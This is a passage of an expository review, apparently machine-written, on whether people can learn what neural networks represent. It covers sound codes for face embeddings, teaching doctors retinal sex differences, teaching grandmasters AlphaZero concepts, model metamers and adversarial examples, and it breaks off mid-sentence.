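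Preserving distances can also make the sounds harder to use. Kim and colleagues found that, under this constraint, different faces produced a narrower range of musical notes than the recordings contained. To counter this, they added a second discriminator, which examines the features used to measure distance instead of the raw sound wave. They also changed the distance measure so that notes from different instrument families count as far apart, because they expected listeners to find such differences easier to hear and remember. They checked the result with numerical measures and plots, which cannot confirm that listeners do.

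### Codes designed by an autoencoder

The BrainPort and the vOICe apply a rule that an engineer wrote down. It treats every possible picture alike, including random patterns of dots that no camera will ever record. Tóth (2019), in *Autoencoding sensory substitution*, argues that this wastes capacity and makes the sounds longer than they need to be. For this master's thesis, supervised by Lauri Parkkonen, he trained an autoencoder to devise the code. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs the input from the compressed version. In Tóth's system the compressed version controls a sound:

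1. Software reduces the camera picture to outlines.
2. An encoder network goes over the outlines in several passes. On each pass it sets the loudness, pitch and direction of a few short sounds, and how these change over time.
3. A synthesiser plays the sounds to the user.
4. A decoder network uses the same settings to draw on a blank canvas, adding something on every pass.
5. Training adjusts both networks so that the finished drawing looks more like the original outlines.

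Extra terms in the loss encourage natural links between image and sound, such as a higher pitch for objects higher in the image and sound from the right for objects on the right.

The decoder processes only the settings that produce the sound, not the sound itself, so Tóth calls it a "deaf" decoder. He also built decoders that analysed the sound. These learned to put a hand in the right place but failed to draw the fingers. A good reconstruction by the deaf decoder therefore shows that the settings contain the picture, but not that a person could recover it by ear.

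Tóth was the only participant in his experiments. He spent five days blindfolded and practised for about five hours, holding his own hand in front of the camera so that he could feel the posture he was hearing. The autoencoder's training images contained 15 hand postures, but the test used only five of them, shown by another person. For each one, Tóth guessed until he was right. Across 84 observations, he needed significantly fewer guesses than someone choosing at random. He doesn't report how often his first guess was right, but if the 84 observations are test cases, his statistic implies a rate of at most about 37%, compared with 20% by chance.

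Part of the difficulty arose because Tóth had accidentally left on the random noise that autoencoders of this kind add during training, so the same hand sounded slightly different each time. In a second experiment, he listened to tell whether a beer can or a gear was on a table, then reached for it. He named the object correctly 73% of the time, compared with 45% when the sounds came from the model trained on hands. The hand model was a useful control because its sounds were comparable but had little to do with the objects.

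These results show that a person can get some information from a code that a network has devised. But Tóth reports that autoencoders trained on the same pictures with the same settings produced very different codes, so updating a device might make a user's training worthless. He suggests explaining to users which properties of the sound correspond to which parts of the drawing, but someone first has to work that out. For the table sounds, he resorted to cluster analysis to find where the shape of the object was encoded. A researcher who used such a code to study a network would also have to interpret the network that produced the code.

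*AudioViewer* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does the opposite, turning speech into a video of changing faces, intended for deaf people. It links an autoencoder for sound to one for images, with a distance-preserving term much like the one used to turn faces into sounds. In an experiment, nine people watched the face video for one of four words at a time, chose which word it was and then saw the correct answer. After 16 rounds, they chose correctly 87.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% when the same words appeared as spectrograms and 25% expected from guessing.

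Unlike the face-sound test, this experiment gave people feedback and repetition, and they improved. But it used only four words, so people could have memorised what each one looked like, allowing for differences between speakers. They still found the pair "that" and "there" somewhat difficult.

Song and colleagues also found that keeping the most information did not give the best display. A simple linear method preserved the sound far more accurately than their networks did but produced choppy video, so they accepted some loss in return for images that changed smoothly. It also helped to separate what was said from how it was said. When the display showed only the speaker's style, people's accuracy at telling male from female speakers rose from 43% to 78%. The researchers could make this separation because their recordings came with labels for speech sounds and speakers, but nobody has comparable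 labels for everything a face embedding encodes.

### Which faces are alike, but not why

If someone practised with the face sounds for months and could reliably hear how far apart two embeddings were, they could predict some of the network's mistakes. A face recogniser treats two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough, so it would be likely to confuse two strangers who sounded almost identical. People had little chance to make such predictions with the single-score melanoma sound. For any particular pair, showing the distance as a number on a screen would work just as well. Sound might help someone going through many faces to notice a resemblance they hadn't thought to check, but no one has tested this.

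The listener still wouldn't know why the network places two faces close together. A distance combines the differences in all 128 numbers, so a distance of 0.4 could mean that a single number differs by 0.4 or that all 128 differ by about 0.035. The faces might differ in quite different ways in these two cases.

The sound contains more than the distances, since the generator receives all 128 numbers. After enough practice, a listener might notice, for example, that bearded faces tend to have a particular buzz. But the network could be responding to the beard, the shape of the jaw or the lighting in photographs of bearded men. Finding out which would require changing one while keeping the others the same. Kim and colleagues did identify traits that neighbouring faces shared, such as skin tone and hair colour, but they did so by looking at the photographs.

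Voice recognition offers a way to get closer to the reasons, because people can listen to the voices themselves and don't have to learn a code. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LISE*, split the embeddings of a voice-recognition network into 35 components. Their method approximates each embedding e as a weighted sum of the components:

e ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₃₅w₃₅

The w are directions that all voices share, and the c say how much of each direction a voice has. No c can be negative, so one component can't cancel out another, and the training keeps the directions close to perpendicular so they overlap little. Nobody has to label the voices. The 35 weights replace up to 512 numbers and preserve most of what the network needs to recognise speakers. The network's error rate rose from 2.30% to 3.08% on one system and from 1.80% to 2.10% on another.

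For each component, 25 listeners heard three of the voices with the highest weights and three of those with the lowest. They then decided which group each of two or three new voices belonged to. They were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 59.1% for components from principal component analysis, a standard method that allows negative weights. Some listeners volunteered descriptions, such as "Deep resonant voice" for one component and "Male, creaky voice" for another.

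A person can therefore learn something about the properties the network uses to sort voices, as well as which voices it places together. But the test was fairly easy, because the new voices came from the extreme ends of a ranking of 5,994 speakers, and most voices lie in between. The descriptions of four of the five best-recognised components mentioned the speaker's sex, so listeners may often have succeeded by noticing whether the voice was male or female. Three of the 35 components reflected the language spoken more than the voice.

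The descriptions also don't show that the network relies on creakiness or resonance to tell people apart. Researchers could test that by changing the weight of one component and seeing which speakers the network then confuses. Wu and colleagues did something similar for a rival method, removing its 512 dimensions one at a time to find the 35 that mattered most for recognition. Listeners given those 35 were 49.0% accurate, no better than guessing, which suggests that in that case people could not hear the dimensions the network relied on most.

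## Doctors and grandmasters taught what a network had found

People must master a code before they can learn about a network from the face sounds. Two research groups avoided this by teaching with material that experts already worked with, photographs of the eye in one case and chess positions in the other. Each group had used a network to find something the experts didn't know. The learners could also check their answers, which is hard to arrange for most displays of a network's activity. Those in the eye study checked against the patient's sex, a fact about the world, while those in the chess study checked against the network's choice of move, a fact about the network.

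### Fourteen guesses about the eye

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows the blood vessels and the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists study these photographs for signs of disease but can't tell from them whether the patient is male or female. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried to find out which differences a network had picked up and whether doctors could learn to see them.

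They trained their network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes because some diseases may be more common in one sex, and the network might have relied on those. They then worked from pictures of the network's behaviour towards facts about eyes:

1. They made saliency maps, which highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
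2. They altered photographs so as to raise the network's output for "male" or "female" as far as possible. The "male" versions acquired thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. In the "female" versions the disc faded.
3. From these pictures they took two general ideas, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent optic disc, and turned them into 14 hypotheses about things they could measure.
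4. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs and counted nine differences.
5. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for the number of tests. Five held up.

The table gives the size of each difference as a multiple of the standard deviation, so that 1 is large and 0.2 is small.

| Measurement | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
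| Number of nodes in a map of the vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darkness of the ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total length of the vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
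| Size of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

All five verified measurements were higher in men. After the first 100 photographs, the evidence that men have larger optic discs also seemed very strong, with a p-value below 0.0001, but it disappeared in the second test. Every difference shrank in that test, which is normal when researchers select the largest effects from a small sample.

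The count of nine is slightly off, because ten measurements had p-values below 0.05 in the first 100 photographs. The tenth, vessel coverage around the fovea, is missing from the results of the second test. The published p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests. One-sided tests are defensible here because each hypothesis predicted a direction, but with two-sided tests only the nodes, the branches and the dark ring would have remained significant after the correction.

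### Fifteen minutes of teaching

To see whether people could use these differences, Delavari and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each trial showed a man's retina and a woman's side by side, and the participant had to pick the man's, with no time limit. After 100 trials without feedback, participants watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the differences, such as the darker ring in men. They practised on 50 pairs with feedback and then took the 100-trial test again. The teaching and practice together took about 15 minutes.

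| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| 31 novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups began by guessing, and both improved by about 14 percentage points. Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that professionals take years to learn. Once researchers identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, novices did about as well as the professionals. In both cases the hard part may be finding the feature, which the network helped to do for the retinas.

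The described differences are small and may not account for the whole improvement. If values for men and women follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man's retina has more nodes than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58% of the time. Someone who measured all five properties perfectly and combined them optimally would score roughly 65% if the properties were unrelated. The measures of nodes, branches and length surely overlap, so the true maximum is probably lower. Yet people judging by eye scored 66%.

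The photographs in the test may have shown larger differences than the 400 used for verification. Or the participants may have noticed something else during the 50 practice pairs, since feedback alone can teach people to tell categories apart. A group that practised on the same pairs without the presentation would have helped settle this. *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons* (Orr, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with ultrasound videos of the heart. Some novices trained on videos in which a network had coloured the left ventricle red, others trained on plain videos, and about half of each group switched to the other type for the test. But the network marked a region that cardiologists already examine, so its overlay contained no new discovery.

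### Why the scores are comparable, and what remained untaught

The network's AUC was 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. These figures are directly comparable to the participants' scores, because the AUC is how often the network would be right in the two-choice test if it picked the photograph with the higher "male" score.

For example, suppose three men's photographs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two women's score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six possible pairs of one man and one woman. The man's photograph scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, and choosing the higher-scoring photograph as the man's would be right for 83% of the pairs.

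The comparison would be unfair if people had judged one photograph at a time, which is harder. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on patients with diabetic eye disease, reports a network with an AUC of 0.72 that classified only 66% of single photographs correctly.

The trained participants therefore did about as well as the network on its harder set of photographs and somewhat worse than it did on the easier one. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the network had found. But the network had learned only part of what a retinal photograph reveals. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 after training on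 about 174,000 photographs, and Poplin's network reached 0.97 with about 1.8 million.

At an AUC of 0.97, a network would pick the man's retina in 97 pairs out of 100. Guessing gives 50 and the trained participants got 66, so they had gained about 16 of the 47 points between chance and the network. These networks were tested on other photographs, so the true gap may differ somewhat, but the gap is so large that the change of photographs probably doesn't explain most of it.

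Some of the missing information probably lies around the fovea. Korot and colleagues' network correctly classified 85% of eyes with a healthy fovea but only 69% of eyes with foveal disease. None of the five verified differences concerns the fovea. Only one hypothesis about the fovea went through both tests, and it failed the second.

Other parts of what a network finds may be hard for anyone to see. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that graders had rejected because the vessels, optic disc or central retina were not clear enough. It still classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% of the good ones. The researchers suggest that it responds to slight variations in brightness that people probably can't distinguish. If so, better teaching would help only if someone exaggerated these variations or converted them into another form.

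People can also find useful differences without a network. Korot and colleagues cite a study in which Yamashita and colleagues combined measurements such as the angles of the retinal vessels and reached an AUC of 0.78, higher than that of the network used in the teaching. However, the study tested about 40 measurements on a small group of young people, and Delavari and colleagues object that it did not correct for so many tests.

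A larger network would have produced better visualisations, but in the third step a person would still have had to look at them and think of something to measure. The 2025 follow-up stops at about that step. Its saliency maps highlighted the central retina in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage women's and men's eyes differently, but they did not test this on new patients or teach it to doctors.

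### A chess idea as a direction in activation space

The chess study started from a network's activations instead of pictures. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many of the network's representations correspond to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack.

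They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a concept vector, a direction in the activation space of one layer. The layer they mainly used has 16,384 units. The vector gives any chess position a score for how strongly the concept is present, a weighted sum of the activations like the one for left-right contrast in the toy network. But there someone had chosen the direction by hand, whereas Schut's team needed to find directions that nobody had named:

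1. They selected positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final version and a slightly weaker one preferred different moves. Whatever decides such a position is something AlphaZero learned late.
2. They ran the search and kept the line of play that AlphaZero chose, along with lines that it had explored and rated as clearly worse.
3. They recorded the layer's activations at each step of every line.
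4. They looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step.

For one rejected line, they write the last step as

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines, and v · zₜ⁺ and v · zₜ⁻ are their concept scores. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most entries to exactly zero. As printed, the problem has a useless solution, because a vector of zeros satisfies every condition, so in practice solving it requires a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two scores.

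The example below has three units, two steps and a minimum gap of 1. The smallest vector that works is (2.5, 0, 0).

| Step | Line | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Rejected | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Chosen | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | Rejected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The chosen line scores 1.25 higher at the first step and 1 higher at the second. Unit 2 alone can't separate the lines this way, because its value is lower in the chosen line at step 1 and higher at step 2. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

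A few dozen such conditions are too few to determine a vector with 16,384 entries. The procedure will find a vector for almost any position, and many of these vectors will describe something peculiar to that position or an idea that players already know.

### Two filters

To filter out accidental concepts, Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to another AI system. For each concept, they collected positions in which the chosen line scored higher on the concept than a rejected line, and called them prototypes. For the student, they used the most recent version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others.

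Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes improved more, even on random positions, so part of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The paper gives the figure together with the rule for choosing a student, so it's unclear how many concepts failed because a student couldn't learn them and how many because no version of AlphaZero qualified as a student.

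The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the layer's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' spanned 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions from each set. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

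"Novel" has a limited meaning here, because the filter compares how AlphaZero represents two collections of games and doesn't test what grandmasters know. A player might understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers taught the surviving concepts to four of the world's strongest players. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part. It reports that the players had two hours for puzzles from three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then had one hour to study AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and two hours for new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct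 if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reasons for it.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The journal version counts 15 puzzles, which makes the score 47%, but still lists the old improvement of 6 percentage points instead of 9.

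One grandmaster improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on puzzles about a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with provoking weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one of the first puzzles, this player moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. In one continuation, this lets White profitably sacrifice the queen, which would lose if the pawn had not moved. After studying such lines, the player found AlphaZero's move in two new positions.

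Another concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, but not all of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero allows that reply, evaluates the rook as badly placed and keeps pushing the pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept, and suggest that people give material and king safety more weight than AlphaZero does.

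### How much the scores can support

Five of the 11 additional correct answers came from the player who had started with none and so could not get worse. Across the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But players solve whole puzzles, so the standard error must be at least about 0.32 to fit these counts. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. It might still pass the usual test of significance, but it is much weaker evidence.

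The puzzles after the teaching had to differ from those before it, because the players had seen the solutions to the early ones. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other.

A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the AI student had been compared with one that studied random positions. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, any strong player might conclude that the answer is probably a quiet or odd-looking move and start looking for one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think grandmasters are less prone to it because they look for surprising moves anyway. That may be true, but the AI student's result shows that lessons built around one concept can also improve play in general. A control group of four more grandmasters, given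 AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, would have shown how much of the gain depended on the concepts.

At least one participant, Kramnik, also knew AlphaZero already, because he had co-written the paper with McGrath and colleagues. The published scores are anonymous, so readers can't check whether familiarity with AlphaZero's style made a difference.

Matching AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good chess. In one puzzle, several moves were reasonable, and Schut and colleagues describe the selection of that puzzle as a shortcoming of their method. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. When the goal is to learn about AlphaZero, however, its move is the right standard, even where a person would have good reason to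 play differently.

### The network's representation, or a rule that agrees with it

A person can match the two-pixel toy network's answer every time by looking at the picture and picking the brighter side, without knowing anything about the network's three units. So we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the doctors or the grandmasters learned how a network represents its input.

The doctors learned a rule about eyes, which may not be the rule the network uses. Both rounds of testing compared men's retinas with women's, but neither checked whether the network relied on the nodes or the dark ring. The researchers could have brightened the ring in men's photographs to see whether the network's answers changed, much as other researchers rescaled voices to test a network that classifies speakers. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the visualisations as a source of ideas, not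 as an exact account of how the network decides.

They could also have compared which pairs the trained participants and the network got wrong. Two judges who are each right 66% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will agree on only about 55% of pairs. If the participants and the network had mostly failed on the same pairs, they would probably have been using similar information. They could have reached equal scores using quite different information.

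The grandmasters came closer than the doctors to learning about a network. They were scored on how well they predicted AlphaZero's choices, mostly in positions where they would at first have played something else. That is a harder test of understanding a network than recognising lesions. But they predicted those choices from the chessboard and never saw an activation. The concept vector was used only to select the examples. A player who concluded "worry less about material and look at the whole board" might have improved just as much without learning anything that corresponds to the vector.

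It is hard even to say what the grandmasters should have learned. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the concepts themselves, and they admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They tried to clarify this with a graph linking the new concepts to familiar ones such as space. But according to the 2023 version of the paper, the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so any single link does little to identify a concept.

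The vector makes a more direct test possible. Because it assigns a score to every position, researchers could show a trained grandmaster two new lines of play and ask which one scores higher. They could also push AlphaZero's activations along the vector and ask the grandmaster to predict how its choice of move would change. Schut and colleagues pushed activations along vectors for strategic themes that people had already labelled, and AlphaZero became better at puzzles on those themes. Those vectors therefore seem to influence its play, which makes it more plausible that the new ones do too, but the grandmasters' scores don't depend on whether the new ones influence its play.

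In another approach, experts describe a network's own categories. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, an automated process sorted retinal scans into clusters without clinical labels. Two teams of specialists then looked at ten random scans from each cluster and named up to three features that most of the scans shared. If the specialists could then place new scans in the right clusters, they would have learned something about how the network groups images, whether or not the groups matter medically. They could still be using a different property from the one the network uses, if both happen to occur in the same scans. To rule that out, researchers would need scans that have one property but not the other, and a random sample of ordinary patients may contain very few.

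## Images and sounds that networks recognise and people do not

The doctors and grandmasters learned to agree with a network more often, but they may have used their own rules. People should find it easier to learn what a network itself represents if it groups pictures and sounds much as they do. An illustration in MIT News' *Study* suggests that networks may not group them this way. It shows a photograph of a bear next to a chaotic pattern that produces the same response in a network.

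A model metamer is an artificial input that gives a network nearly the same activations as a natural one. The name comes from research on colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical to people (*MAME*, 2025).

### Turning noise into a metamer

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise objects or spoken words. They used the same procedure for pictures and sounds:

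1. Run a natural picture through the network and record the activations A at a chosen layer.
2. Run random noise through the network and record its activations A′ at the same layer.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, which is the distance between the two patterns of activation relative to the size of the first.
4. Work out how each pixel affects the mismatch, adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeat this 24,000 times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

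The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired natural inputs matched each other.

The two-pixel toy network shows why more pictures can be metamers at later layers. Picture A has a brightness of 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and its output is 0.7. Suppose the procedure starts from noise of (0.5, 0.4), which has an output of 0.1. To match only A's output, it brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one equally until the picture is (0.8, 0.1), which also gives 0.7. This picture is a metamer of A at the output but not at the layer before, where unit 3 is 0 for the new picture and 0.1 for A. Only A produces all three of A's activations. Later layers in a deep network also can't recover a difference that an earlier layer has discarded.

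### Recognition from early to late layers

About 20 people took part in each experiment. In the image experiments, they saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In the sound experiments, they heard a two-second clip and chose the word they heard in the middle from a list of 793.

Metamers from the early layers resembled the originals, and people recognised them. People's accuracy fell at later layers, and at the last ones it was close to chance for all ten standard vision networks. It also dropped sharply for both speech networks. The networks still classified the metamers correctly. Many late-layer pictures look like static, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so the pictures did not consistently resemble other objects.

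Poor matching doesn't explain people's low scores on metamers, because the network's activations for a metamer and its original usually had a correlation close to 1. The short viewing time doesn't explain them either, since people recognised roughly nine out of ten natural pictures under the same conditions. But nobody had practised on metamers for more than a few minutes, so the scores only measure untrained recognition.

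Feather and colleagues tried several changes that might have brought the networks closer to people:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on much larger collections of pictures | Still poor at the last layers |
| Training without category labels | Better at some middle layers, still near chance at the last |
| Training on pictures with altered textures, to encourage the use of shape | No improvement |
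| Favouring smooth pictures when making the metamers | Some improvement |
| Training on pictures with small random changes | No benefit comparable to adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural pictures |
| Filtering the signal before each reduction in resolution | Large improvement at middle layers, little at the last |

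At each step of adversarial training, researchers find a small change to a picture, often invisible to people, that makes the network misclassify it. They then train the network to give the altered picture its original label. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a network resisted such changes and how recognisable its metamers were. Adversarial training must therefore make metamers more recognisable through something other than resistance alone.

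The researchers also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from networks with standard training, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. The metamers that other networks recognised also tended to be the ones people recognised. Much of the mismatch with people therefore seems to be specific to each network.

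*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that matching several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable pictures. A display that combined several networks might therefore be easier to relate to the world, but it would reveal less about any one of them.

People might have equally strange metamers, unique to each person. Nobody can check, because the procedure requires complete access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues think this possibility is unlikely to explain the gap between people and networks, since changes to training and design reduced the networks' peculiarities, which shows that a recognition system doesn't need them. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that human brains lack such peculiarities.

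### A dog and static on the same display

Suppose a user has perfectly learned a display of one of these late layers. The display would feel the same for a photograph of a dog and for a metamer that looks like static, so the user would perceive a dog both times. More practice would not help, because the display is almost identical in the two cases.

Every sensory substitution device discards some information. The BrainPort reduces a picture to about 400 points, so many pictures feel alike on the tongue. These pictures have roughly the same layout of light and dark, and a sighted person might also confuse them from far enough away. A similar layout can't explain why a network would confuse a dog with static.

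How much this matters depends on the purpose of the display. Someone using it to perceive the world would rarely encounter a metamer by chance, because making one takes thousands of deliberate adjustments. Feather and colleagues note that networks often agree with people about natural inputs but differ from them on unusual ones. The user would be at risk mainly if someone tried to deceive the network or if the input was unlike its training data.

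Someone viewing the network's activations would notice that it treats this static as a dog only if they could also see the picture. A display for interpretability should therefore show the input alongside the activations. Using an early layer would avoid most of these confusions, but its activations remain close to the original picture and reveal less about how the network classifies it.

### Predictive patterns that people overlook

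Networks also respond to differences that people barely see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the networks are often using patterns that do predict the right answer, whereas many researchers had regarded this sensitivity as a defect.

They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x. For two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the correct class. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted small change to each picture. Suppose the average is 0.5. If the permitted changes can lower this average by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.3 or above, and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 0.8, it can fall to −0.3, and the feature then tends to point to the wrong class.

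To test whether such fragile features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph of a dog, for example, and choose a target class such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the photograph "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it, and test that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

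| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing evidence. In that version, every altered dog might be labelled "cat", and every altered cat labelled as some other class. A network that learned only what people see in these pictures would misclassify nearly every ordinary photograph. The new networks did far better than that, so they must have learned predictive patterns that people overlook. The random version is a little less clear, because the small changes may also have made some visible features slightly predictive of the new labels.

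Not every adversarial change reveals a predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for this second kind. A person learning from a network's odd responses would need to know which kind they had found, because only a predictive pattern carries information about the world.

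Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on fragile features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This may be an argument for a sensory display, since a person can learn to use a signal without having a name for it. But a fragile feature would be less reliable than the compass belt's signal, because a change to the picture that people can't see could reverse it.

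### How well people anticipate a network's mistakes

People do pick up some of what networks respond to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports experiments in which people saw 48 strange patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Asked to "think like a machine", people chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

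That last figure makes the agreement between people and the network look stronger than it was. In a reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out that it includes anyone who matched the network on as few as two of the 48 pictures. The average person matched it on about five, or 10%, compared with 2% by chance. Zhou and Firestone ran two versions of the 48-label test, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the pictures.

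Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong answers more plausible. One picture contained a bright orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano. People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit an orange curve. Across ten such pictures, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. With random alternatives, agreement on the same pictures was 49.8%. People seem to have used obvious colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, as BrainPort users may have done with the banana.

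These patterns were easy to see, unlike most adversarial changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested subtle changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to make networks favour a different class. They had unlimited time to answer questions such as which version of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. The smallest changes shifted each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

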